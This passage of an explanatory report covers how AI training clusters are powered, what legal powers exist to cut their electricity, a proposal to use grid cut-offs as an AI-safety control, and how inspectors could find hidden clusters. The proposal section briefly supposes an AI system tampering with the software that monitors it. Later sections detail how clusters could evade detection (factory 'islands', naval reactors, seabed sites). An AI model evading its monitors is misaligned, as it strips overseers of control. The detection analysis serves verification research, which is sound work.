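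Thomas checked permits and satellite images and found only about 2 GW operating, at four projects, with another 1.1 GW of generating equipment under construction. Developers had permits for 32 GW. The remaining 53 GW, or 60% of the total, consisted of announcements and early plans. Thomas expects around 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later, depending mostly on permits. In New Jersey, for instance, the cloud company Nebius has promised Microsoft computing capacity in nine instalments, and seven of them depend on a gas plant that still lacked an air permit.

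The Trump administration has encouraged the shift with its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to protect households from higher bills. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March 2026, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) allows companies to "build, bring, or buy" power, though people often describe it as a promise by AI companies to supply their own. A company can meet the pledge by paying for a new power plant 200 miles away and taking delivery over public lines, which leaves its cluster as exposed to the grid as before.

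One promise in the pledge may even give utilities more leverage over the companies. The companies agree to pay for the power and lines built for them whether or not they use them, so a utility has less reason to avoid threatening a large customer.

*Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed the voluntary pledge by the time Trump expanded it in July. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) gives a new 900 MW Crusoe campus in Abilene as an example of a site powered entirely by its own gas plant and batteries. Thomas found only 360 MW of on-site generation running in Abilene at about that time, so the project was still largely a plan.

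### One training run at many sites

A developer can also avoid depending on any one power supply by splitting a training run among several sites. Epoch AI disagrees with the common view, which Thomas repeats, that all the chips in a run must be in one place. In 2025 it worked out how to divide a 10 GW run among 23 hypothetical data centres, each beside a gas plant in the eastern United States that stands idle for much of the year. The total power use would be the same, but no site would need more than about 800 MW, and the average would be 435 MW.

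The sites would work in lockstep, as the chips in a single cluster do. Each would train a full copy of the model on its share of every batch, then exchange its proposed changes with the others. The difficulty is keeping the chips busy while the sites exchange these changes over 4,800 km of fibre.

Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far larger than any whose size is public. To finish in a hundred days, the cluster would have to complete a batch every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange between sites, so that the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. Light crosses 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds. Sending the changes to the parameters would take about 190 milliseconds, even over links of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large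 transatlantic cable.

Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. Together that is less than 1% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, excluding chips.

Epoch AI sees three drawbacks to spreading training across grids. More links mean more things that can fail, a fibre route through many states needs many permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the network could carry. Current methods are moving toward needing less communication, because much of the computing now goes into having models generate practice attempts and synthetic data. That work is easier to spread out than the conventional training Epoch AI used as its worst case.

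Companies have already split training between locations on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 km apart. In November 2025, after Epoch AI's study, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to a new one in Atlanta, also about 1,000 km away, to train models as one system. The announcement included no measurements from such a run. Training across two distant sites is therefore well within reach. Training across 23 has only been calculated, though the calculation is based on equipment already on sale.

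Splitting a training run across sites makes it less vulnerable only if the software can keep training when a site drops out. In that case, losing the largest of the 23 sites would slow the run by about 8%. Otherwise, an outage at any of the 23 sites would stop the whole run, whereas before the split only an outage at its single site could.

The design also creates a new kind of dependence, because a developer that agrees to cut its use when demand peaks gets power sooner but gives someone else the right to reduce it. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid has room for 76 GW of new data centres if they make such cuts for about 22 hours a year.

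Spreading a training run across sites in one country makes it harder to spot but does not protect it from that country's government. Using sites in several countries might, but exchanging data between them could slow the run. If the data had to cross the Atlantic on the MAREA cable alone, each exchange would take about six seconds, longer than the computing itself, and the run could take more than twice as long. Researchers are developing methods that exchange much less data, but Epoch AI doubts that training over the ordinary internet will produce frontier models.

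### What each substitute defeats

The table assumes that the operator has already installed the substitute and that it is large enough for the whole cluster.

| Substitute | Grid outage of an hour | Grid outage of a month | Order to the utility to cut supply | Gas pipeline failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Yes | No | No | For an hour or two |
| Diesel generators | Yes | Only with constant deliveries | For days | For days |
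| On-site gas, no grid connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| On-site gas and a grid connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the grid can carry the full load |
| Reactor on site | Doubtful, as it may shut down | No | Only if the reactor keeps its own outside supply | Yes |
| Geothermal plant | Yes, if it can run alone | Yes, if it can run alone | Yes | Yes |
| Several linked sites | Mostly, at reduced speed | Mostly, at reduced speed | Only if the order does not cover every site | Mostly, at reduced speed |

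On-site gas combined with a grid connection leaves the fewest weaknesses in a developer's power supply, and many developers are moving toward it. They start operating on their own turbines, connect to the grid later and keep the turbines as backup. If a grid operator curtails such a site during a shortage, the grid gets the relief it needs, but training continues on the turbines. A government that tried to cap training through the utilities would therefore not reach developers who could afford their own plants.

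A grid operator cannot disconnect a site that has no grid connection, and it has little reason to want to. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) explains that on-site generation takes both the demand and the supply off the public grid. Shutting the cluster down would therefore free no electricity for homes, only gas, which matters in a cold week when homes need it for heating.

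Whoever controls the gas could still stop the cluster by closing a pipeline valve, which works about as quickly as opening a circuit breaker. But the people with authority over pipelines are mostly not the ones who ration electricity. Land offices, air regulators and courts also have a say, but they act over months and have the most influence before a plant opens. About 96% of the on-site capacity that Thomas counted was still only permitted or announced, so governments that want to influence how those plants run can still attach conditions to many of the pipelines and air permits.

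## Who can lawfully cut or ration a data centre's power

Utilities, grid operators and energy ministers can all lawfully reduce a data centre's electricity supply or disconnect it. Lawmakers gave them these powers to prevent blackouts, not to slow AI. Most of these powers still let a data centre keep computing on its own generators. To restrain AI by limiting its electricity, a government would have to stretch an existing law or pass a new one.

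### Load shedding

If demand for electricity exceeds what power plants can produce, the grid's frequency falls, and the whole grid can collapse unless someone cuts demand. American reliability standards therefore require grid operators to plan for load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers.

Grid operators announce shortages on a three-level scale. At the third level, Energy Emergency Alert 3 (EEA 3), they are interrupting customers who pay for an uninterrupted supply, or are about to. Before interrupting these customers, they must run every available power plant and call on customers who have agreed to use less in an emergency. Google has such agreements with American utilities, covering up to 1 GW of its data centres' demand.

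During the Texas storm of February 2021, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand. ERCOT sets the total and each utility decides which customers to disconnect. Austin's utility, for example, disconnected Samsung's chip factory. A training cluster with its own substation would be an obvious candidate in such an emergency, because disconnecting one can save as much power as cutting off hundreds of thousands of homes, with far fewer switches to operate.

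Many American building codes let fire and building officials disconnect a building from its utilities when it endangers life or property, even if there is no electricity shortage. Firefighters can also have a data centre's generators turned off, which a grid operator usually cannot do. They did this when an AWS data centre in the UAE was on fire. But these officials deal with immediate physical hazards, and a court would be unlikely to accept a training run as one.

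### Texas and the Crusoe order

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers who want 75 MW or more. Those who connect after 2025 must first install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely while ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, is shedding load. When a shortage is close, ERCOT can also have the utility require customers with backup generators to run them or use less power.

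The law adds conditions for data centres that connect beside an existing power plant, because they can absorb electricity that the plant used to send to the public. These projects need approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the first test case. Crusoe planned a 260 MW AI data centre in partnership with Google beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. The data centre would share the farm's grid connection with another Crusoe data centre of about the same size, which the commission had already required to shut down in emergencies.

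ERCOT wanted both data centres, a combined load of 525.5 MW, to disconnect within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. Crusoe and the wind farm's owner called this double counting, since the farm could never give the grid more than 265.5 MW. On 24 July 2026 the commission sided with ERCOT. It reasoned that if only one data centre disconnected, the other would use the wind farm's output and none would reach the grid. ERCOT had also warned that developers could pair a very large data centre with a token generator to shield most of its demand from curtailment.

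Crusoe argued that 30-minute shutdowns could break servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that developers accept in return for a faster connection. For a training run, the risk of losing data is small, because half an hour is normally enough to save a checkpoint.

The data centre's owner gets no payment for disconnecting and cannot join ERCOT's paid schemes for reducing demand. ERCOT has to give an hour's notice when practicable. The conditions bind any later owner, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

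The data centre was still a proposal when the commission approved the conditions, so no emergency had tested them. They require disconnection from ERCOT's grid but do not require the data centre to stop computing. A developer could keep a curtailed data centre running by wiring it to off-grid gas turbines, and the wider Crusoe site has 933 MW of these under construction. White & Case think the shutdown rule could encourage developers to buy long-lasting batteries or build sites with no grid connection.

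### The Energy Department's emergency orders

The federal government's main power over electricity in a crisis comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the Energy Secretary order whatever generation or transmission would best meet an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants. In wartime the Secretary can act without first finding that an emergency exists.

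Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) for data centres in PJM's territory on three occasions in the first seven months of 2026, each time at PJM's request. The first order ran from 26 to 31 January, and an extension took it to 2 February, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) covered 18 to 20 May, when unusual heat left PJM expecting less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. A third order followed in late June, and the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended it to 7 July, after PJM had forecast demand of about 162,860 MW for 2 July.

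All these orders let PJM direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during EEA 3. The May and July orders exempt backup power that serves critical needs, including hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment and defence sites.

PJM does not appear to have used the authority. When the department extended the summer order on 3 July, it wrote that the previous evening's peak had "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), published the day after the May order expired, describes the powers PJM received and mentions no use of them.

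Even if PJM had called on the generators, the data centres could have kept computing, because the orders do not require anyone to compute less. They move demand off the grid to leave more supply for other users. A site with enough generators for its whole load would lose only the diesel it burned. Many of the largest AI sites have far less backup, but the orders require them only to run the generators they have, so the rest of their load could stay on the grid.

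Gibson Dunn read the orders as a sign that the department is increasingly willing to let grid operators compel the use of private backup power. Switching off a cluster for AI safety reasons would be a much larger step, because Section 202(c) focuses on supplying electricity and the department based each of its 2026 orders on a shortage. A government lawyer could point out that the law also mentions emergencies from "other causes", and that delivering power to one customer can mean taking it from another. A court would probably have to decide whether those arguments were enough.

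### NERC's alert and its plan to register data centres

NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that run the North American grid, but so far do not treat data centres as a regulated group. On 4 May 2026 NERC sent those companies a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind and, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), only the third in its 58-year history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large customers had been dropping off the grid, or making its power oscillate, within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Less than three months later, the Virginia data centres did the same on a far larger scale.

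NERC's alert lists seven actions for grid companies, such as studying grid stability around large computing sites at least once a year. Companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions by 3 August. However, the actions themselves are not mandatory, and NERC cannot penalise companies for ignoring them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert gives nobody a new right to disconnect a data centre.

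NERC's plan to register large computing sites could matter more than its alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) gives the criteria for a "computational load entity" as at least 20 MW of connected load, including at least 1 MW of computing, and a grid connection at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) would make these entities subject to reliability standards, which are enforceable, unlike the alert. NERC took comments on the criteria until 15 May. To create the category, it must amend its rules of procedure, which requires approval from federal regulators.

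At 1.3 kW per chip, 20 MW can power about 15,000 H100s, so registration would cover almost any American site that could host a frontier training run on grid power. It would miss the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine and any site with no grid connection. Regulators would learn who operates a data centre and how it behaves when the voltage dips, but not which models anyone trains there.

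### Cryptocurrency miners in Québec and Kazakhstan

Utilities normally classify customers by how much power they take, but Hydro-Québec, the public utility of the Canadian province of Quebec, also classifies them by what they use their computers for. It has a separate rate for businesses that devote at least 50 kW of capacity to cryptocurrency mining. On two hours' notice, it can cut a miner to 5% of its recent peak demand, for up to 300 hours a year. If a customer applies for power for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years that it is mining, the customer has to pay different connection costs.

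A tariff like this would slow a training run without stopping it. If all 300 hours fell within a 90-day run, they would add 12.5 days, or about 14%, plus restart time. Spread evenly over the year, they would add about three days to the run.

After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan, and its grid was soon short of power. In January 2022 the state grid company, KEGOC, cut off registered miners for about a week. This is the closest precedent for a government using the grid to stop one kind of computing, although the aim was to save electricity.

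Kazakhstan's power cut-off for cryptocurrency miners worked best against those who had registered. The energy ministry had estimated that unregistered miners used about twice as much power as registered ones, and investigators had to find the unregistered sites individually. Any rule that singles out AI training would create the same problem, because operators who declared their training would be the easiest to cut off.

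### Conditions for new connections in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore have rationed new connections rather than cut off data centres that are already connected. Ireland's grid operator has restricted new data centres around Dublin (World Economic Forum, 2026). In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy that requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that can match their demand, and to support new renewable generation.

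Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under strict efficiency standards. Its government now chooses among competing projects. In its latest round it offered at least 200 MW, and possibly more for projects that use novel sources of green energy.

Some of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Johor's cheaper land and power would have attracted some data centres anyway, so it is hard to know how much of its rapid growth the pause caused.

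### A proposal to use these powers for AI safety

In May 2026 Benevolent_Rain, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in wind energy, published an essay on whether governments could use the electricity system to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It argues for studying the idea but does not endorse any particular law. Tests of AI models, company policies and chip controls can all fail, and a control based on electricity would tend to fail for different reasons, so adding one would make it less likely that all the safeguards fail together. An AI system that had tampered with the software monitoring it would still need power, cooling and people to maintain its machines.

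The case for cutting or rationing a data centre's power is weakest when the developer obeys the law, because a regulator could order it to stop training without involving a utility. The case is stronger when the developer refuses to comply, or has lost control of its systems and cannot stop them in the usual way.

The mildest step in the essay is disclosure. A company applying for a very large grid connection would have to declare who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train frontier models or run inference, and whether its generators could keep the site running after a disconnection. Texas already requires large customers to disclose their backup generation, and the European Union requires data centres above 500 kW to report their energy and water use every year.

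The answers could be less informative than they look. In the Texas case, Crusoe transferred the planned data centre to a special-purpose company, Ensign Infrastructure, which became the customer before the commission. A form with space only for the customer's name would have listed Ensign but not Google. An operator can also switch a site from inference to training without changing the equipment, so someone would have to check the declarations regularly.

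Grid operators lack the expertise to inspect data centres for AI safety or cybersecurity. NERC's 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, followed a finding that grid companies generally lacked sufficient procedures even for the electrical risks of large computing sites. Benevolent_Rain suggests dividing the work as construction already does, where a utility often connects a new building only after a local inspector has approved it. An AI-safety or cybersecurity agency would examine the site, and the utility would need only the agency's certificate.

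That would solve the utilities' problem, but the scheme would then depend on an agency with enough expertise and legal authority. A government with such an agency could also require the data centre to get the agency's approval to operate, whether or not the site used the grid.

Making a grid connection conditional on safety requirements would work best while a developer is still waiting for power. Large new connections take years, so an earlier place in the queue or a promise of uninterrupted supply could win substantial concessions. The Texas commission made a similar bargain when it imposed unpaid shutdowns in return for faster access. Such a bargain would offer much less to a site like New Carlisle, which is already running.

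Strict conditions would also give developers a reason to generate their own power, as xAI did in Memphis. Benevolent_Rain therefore suggests extending safety reviews to large private power plants and their fuel contracts. Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Miners left China for Kazakhstan within months, and Singapore's pause probably helped Johor. A frontier cluster is far more expensive to move than a mining farm, and the United States can use export controls to limit where the best chips go. But a developer that has not started building can choose another country.

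The strongest measure in the essay is an emergency cut-off, which a cluster already running could not relocate quickly enough to escape. A cybersecurity or AI-safety authority would first certify that a particular site was contributing to a serious threat. The utility would then disconnect the site under a procedure agreed in advance, with time limits, a record of every decision and a later review.

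A developer with its own power plant could ignore the order unless it also covered the site's generators and gas supply. The essay therefore suggests mapping the physical controls that already exist inside data centres, such as emergency power-off switches. These controls could become targets. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety system meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Anyone who hacked a remote off switch for AI clusters could stop a rival's training run without attacking the grid.

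Cutting off a data centre could also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI system. When drones knocked out AWS's data centres in the UAE, banks and payment companies lost service. The Energy Department could exempt hospitals by name, but this would not protect a hospital that keeps its records in someone else's data centre. Disconnecting a campus that only trains models would do much less harm. But developers can use the same chips for training and inference, so the essay proposes that operators declare in advance which work can wait and which critical services depend on the site.

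A government could easily abuse a power to switch off named computers, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or to silence a service that protesters relied on. Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet during protests in January 2022, weeks before KEGOC cut off the miners. Governments can also stretch emergency powers in countries with independent courts. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has used section 202(c) to keep old coal plants open past their planned closing dates, and opponents have challenged this in court, arguing that there was no real emergency.

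Benevolent_Rain proposes clear criteria, time limits and reviews to prevent abuse of an emergency power. These would help, but they conflict with the power's purpose. If a company can get a court to suspend an order within an hour, the government may be unable to stop a dangerous system in time, but if the company has to wait a month, it could lose a third of a 90-day training run to a government acting in bad faith.

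### Bills and local moratoria

Most attempts to limit data centres' electricity or construction are meant to hold down household bills, protect water supplies or reduce noise for neighbours. The main exception is in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, which would make it harder for developers to move abroad. Congress has not passed the bill.

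Maine came closest to a statewide pause when its legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Local governments have had more success. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking water wells. A local ban can stop a particular campus, but the developer can move the project to another county.

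The pause that affected the most planned computing was in Texas, which has no moratorium. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection, because some had not answered an earlier survey about their power and water use. ERCOT then postponed the next phase of its study of large connection requests, due to begin four days later, until the audit was complete. White & Case put the pending requests at more than 233 GW, more than twice the highest demand the Texas grid has met. The audit covers projects' funding, power, water, local consultation and ownership. It does not change the rules for approving projects and was not meant to slow AI, but it shows that a governor can delay grid connections by sending a letter.

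Even a complete national freeze on new power for AI would leave existing clusters running. Developers could still fit them with more efficient chips and train for longer. If both trends continued at the rates EPRI and Epoch AI have measured, the computation in the largest training run could grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with about fourfold recently. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year.

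## Using electricity to find hidden clusters

A rule that limits training works only if inspectors know where the clusters are. A hidden cluster is one that its owner has not declared to the domestic regulator or treaty parties checking compliance. The largest clusters are hard to conceal because they use so much power and produce so much heat. It is less clear how small a cluster must be to pass for an ordinary building, or how much a determined government could hide.

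### The signs of a cluster and who can see them

The simplest sign of a hidden training cluster is a large, steady load, which anyone with a utility's meter readings can search for. A training cluster draws about the same power day and night, while offices and shops use far less at night. Billing meters usually average power over 15 minutes or longer, so they record the steady load but miss the rapid swings in power during training.

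The equipment around a cluster is visible from above. Epoch AI looks for the substation, backup generators and cooling units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds a way to rule buildings out, since a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Heat is another sign, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the site has to release into air or water.

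A cluster that generates its own power off the grid doesn't appear in the utility's records, but it leaves other evidence. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks that show up in satellite images, and they need a pipeline and usually an air permit.

| Evidence | Whose cooperation an inspector needs | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | The utility, and usually its government | Generate power on site, or share a factory's connection |
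| Satellite images, including heat | Nobody's | Build underground or inside an ordinary industrial building |
| Photographs from aircraft or drones | Whoever controls the airspace | The same |
| Noise and vibration | Whoever controls the land nearby | Dampen the machinery |
| Permits, sales records and informants | Local authorities, suppliers or staff | Buy through front companies and limit who knows |

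Meter readings are the most direct evidence of how much power a site uses, but a foreign inspector can get them only with the help of the state under suspicion. Even a government may struggle to get them from its own companies. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered American cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

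Intercepting communications would be of limited help in finding a hidden cluster, because the heavy traffic of training stays between the chips and the operator can keep the cluster off the internet.

### What researchers have found from public sources

Epoch AI has done the most to show what outsiders can find without anyone's cooperation. Its researchers start from news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then search satellite images of the areas these mention. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found the site by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. A search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio also turned up data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

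In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that his team concentrates on cooling equipment because it is a good clue to power use, from which they can estimate computing power and cost. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But their first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

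Epoch AI has located a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. By September 2026 Epoch AI had covered 86 sites with 44%, and on 3 December it estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Most of the missing half is probably not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and knows the United States best. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW are too obscure to appear in its sources, and these could add up to a lot of computing. Some designs are also hard to recognise from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. A government trying to hide a data centre could presumably disguise it at least as well as Amazon did unintentionally,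 although Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Satellite images are good for checking what a company says about a site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and that the steel was still going up in August. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, taken in spring 2025, showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. By October a satellite image showed 12.

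In both cases, somebody already knew where to look. The Federation's report describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and it concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial estates. Epoch AI found many of its sites through press releases and permits from companies building openly, and someone hiding a cluster would leave as few of these as possible.

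### The 10 MW limit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten tried to establish the smallest cluster that inspectors could find. They conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if the owner doesn't try to hide the site. Below that, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Large clusters are easier to spot than small ones mainly because of their cooling. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller clusters use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings, and their electricity use is also less unusual.

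| Cluster | Power | Cooling | Ordinary sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Hundreds of data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Thousands of data centres, plus hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges |
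| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

Many electricity customers that are not training AI also draw 10 MW or more. The estimate of hundreds of data centres above that size probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese ones. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each and reaching 500 MW at the largest. Chemical plants and other factories that run around the clock also have flat loads. A utility could easily see a 10 MW cluster in its records but could not tell from the size of the load that the customer was training AI.

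The evidence for the satellite limit comes from a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The results would therefore fit a limit of 4 or 5 MW just as well. They also don't show how often the program would mistake a factory for a data centre, which matters more when searching a whole country.

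Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They did not consider the legal and commercial obstacles to inspections. They are much less confident about deliberately concealed clusters, and write that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A 10 MW cluster is small by current standards but can still train a powerful model. Epoch AI rates an H100 at just under 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for training. If 10,000 of them achieved a third of that for a hundred days, they would perform nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest recent training runs, but nearly three times its estimate for GPT-4. Several treaty proposals set compute thresholds well below 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart say the computation chips do per watt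 grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a 10 MW site could do about four times as much after three years. The amount of training inspectors could miss would therefore keep growing even if they got no worse at finding 10 MW sites.

### Hiding the power supply

A state with its own source of electricity could keep a large cluster out of every utility's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval vessels have at least a hundred reactors, each producing from tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. At 1.3 kW per chip, a 50 MW reactor could power about 38,000 H100s. They think that covertly supplying hundreds of megawatts to a training run spread over several sites would be difficult but feasible for a state.

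A nuclear reactor would hide a cluster's electricity supply better than its heat. Reactors turn at most about a third of their heat into electricity, so a site with a reactor producing 50 MW of electricity has to shed 100 MW or more of waste heat from the reactor, plus the 50 MW from the cluster. A site beside the sea or a large river could release the heat into the water. Few countries can build such reactors, and those that can would have to divert one from their navy or build another in secret.

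A cheaper method is to put the cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines this, assuming that data centres and cryptocurrency mines have already been declared under a treaty. It treats a factory as a possible hiding place for a group of chips, or "island", that would account for less than 20% of the factory's load. The largest industrial sites could hide 20,000 chips drawing about 30 MW. An island of about 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand sites could hide one.

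Random inspections could find islands of that size. If an evader spread 20,000 chips across ten of a thousand possible hosts, inspecting about 260 sites would find at least one island with 95% probability. Smaller islands could be hidden in far more places, since some 235,000 sites could host 16 chips, but the evader would also need more of them. According to the study, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would probably find one of 130 such islands. By simple probability, reaching 95% confidence would take about 5,400 inspections, or nearly two years at that rate. A hundred-day run would end long before then, although inspectors might still catch the owner reusing the chips.

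A hidden cluster is harder to find if it runs on electricity from a factory's own power plant, because that electricity never passes through a utility's retail meter. A factory could free up 32 MW by cutting its production, or its sales of surplus power, by 20%. The study argues that someone would notice, because grid operators measure the surplus and many plants report their generation every month. Detection would then depend on accurate statistics, and a government hiding a cluster could falsify them.

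*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre. There are few enough large smelters to make this practical, and inspectors would recognise racks of servers at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends similar checks for hidden rooms in declared data centres, where high power use would not look suspicious.

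Heat is an unreliable way to find a cluster under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated how much a 200 MW cluster on the seabed would warm the water above it. The temperature rise is the power divided by the heat capacity of the water flowing past:

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

P is the power, c the heat capacity of a cubic metre of seawater (about 4 million joules per degree), v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and d the depth to which the heat mixes. If the cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the temperature rise to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster. In still water, even a 150 MW cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so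 an evader would avoid lakes and sheltered bays.

Teague and colleagues nevertheless consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place. Large training runs need constant repairs by hand, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, so satellites could follow the construction. They think a state could more easily use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, with its own power supply. Satellites that detect heat might work better on land. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show heat from individual buildings, but leaves testing this to future research.

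### Why most suspicious sites would be innocent

Even an accurate test would flag mostly ordinary sites, because hidden clusters would be rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with flat loads above 10 MW, 3 of which are hidden clusters. A test based on power records might catch 90% of the clusters and wrongly flag 5% of the other sites. On average, it would flag 2.7 clusters and about 50 ordinary sites, so only about 5% of the flagged sites would be hidden clusters.

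Those odds would be acceptable if inspectors could visit every flagged site, since 53 visits are far fewer than 1,000. They would be a very poor basis for cutting off power or launching an attack, because for every cluster the government hit, it would also hit about 18 factories, hospitals or lawful data centres. A country might also have legitimate reasons to refuse visits to some sites, such as Scher and Thiergart's example of data centres that run a government's classified networks.

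A second test would shorten the list. If satellite images had the same error rates as power records, and their errors were independent, both tests would flag about five sites, half of them clusters. The chance of catching all three clusters would fall from 73% to 53%, but the chance of catching at least one would stay above 99%. Which of these chances matters more depends on whether finding one cluster would expose the whole programme.

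The two tests would rarely be fully independent, because hiding a cluster inside a smelter defeats both. Sales records and informants are useful partly because they could still reveal a cluster hidden this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combining methods like this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another.

The same test would be almost useless for finding small clusters. If the three clusters were among 30,000 loads of around 1 MW, it would flag about 1,500 sites, and only one in 560 of those would be a cluster. The error rates in these examples are invented, and the 5% false-alarm rate affects the result most. Nobody has published a test of power records across a whole country's factories and data centres.

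### Cryptocurrency mining after China's ban

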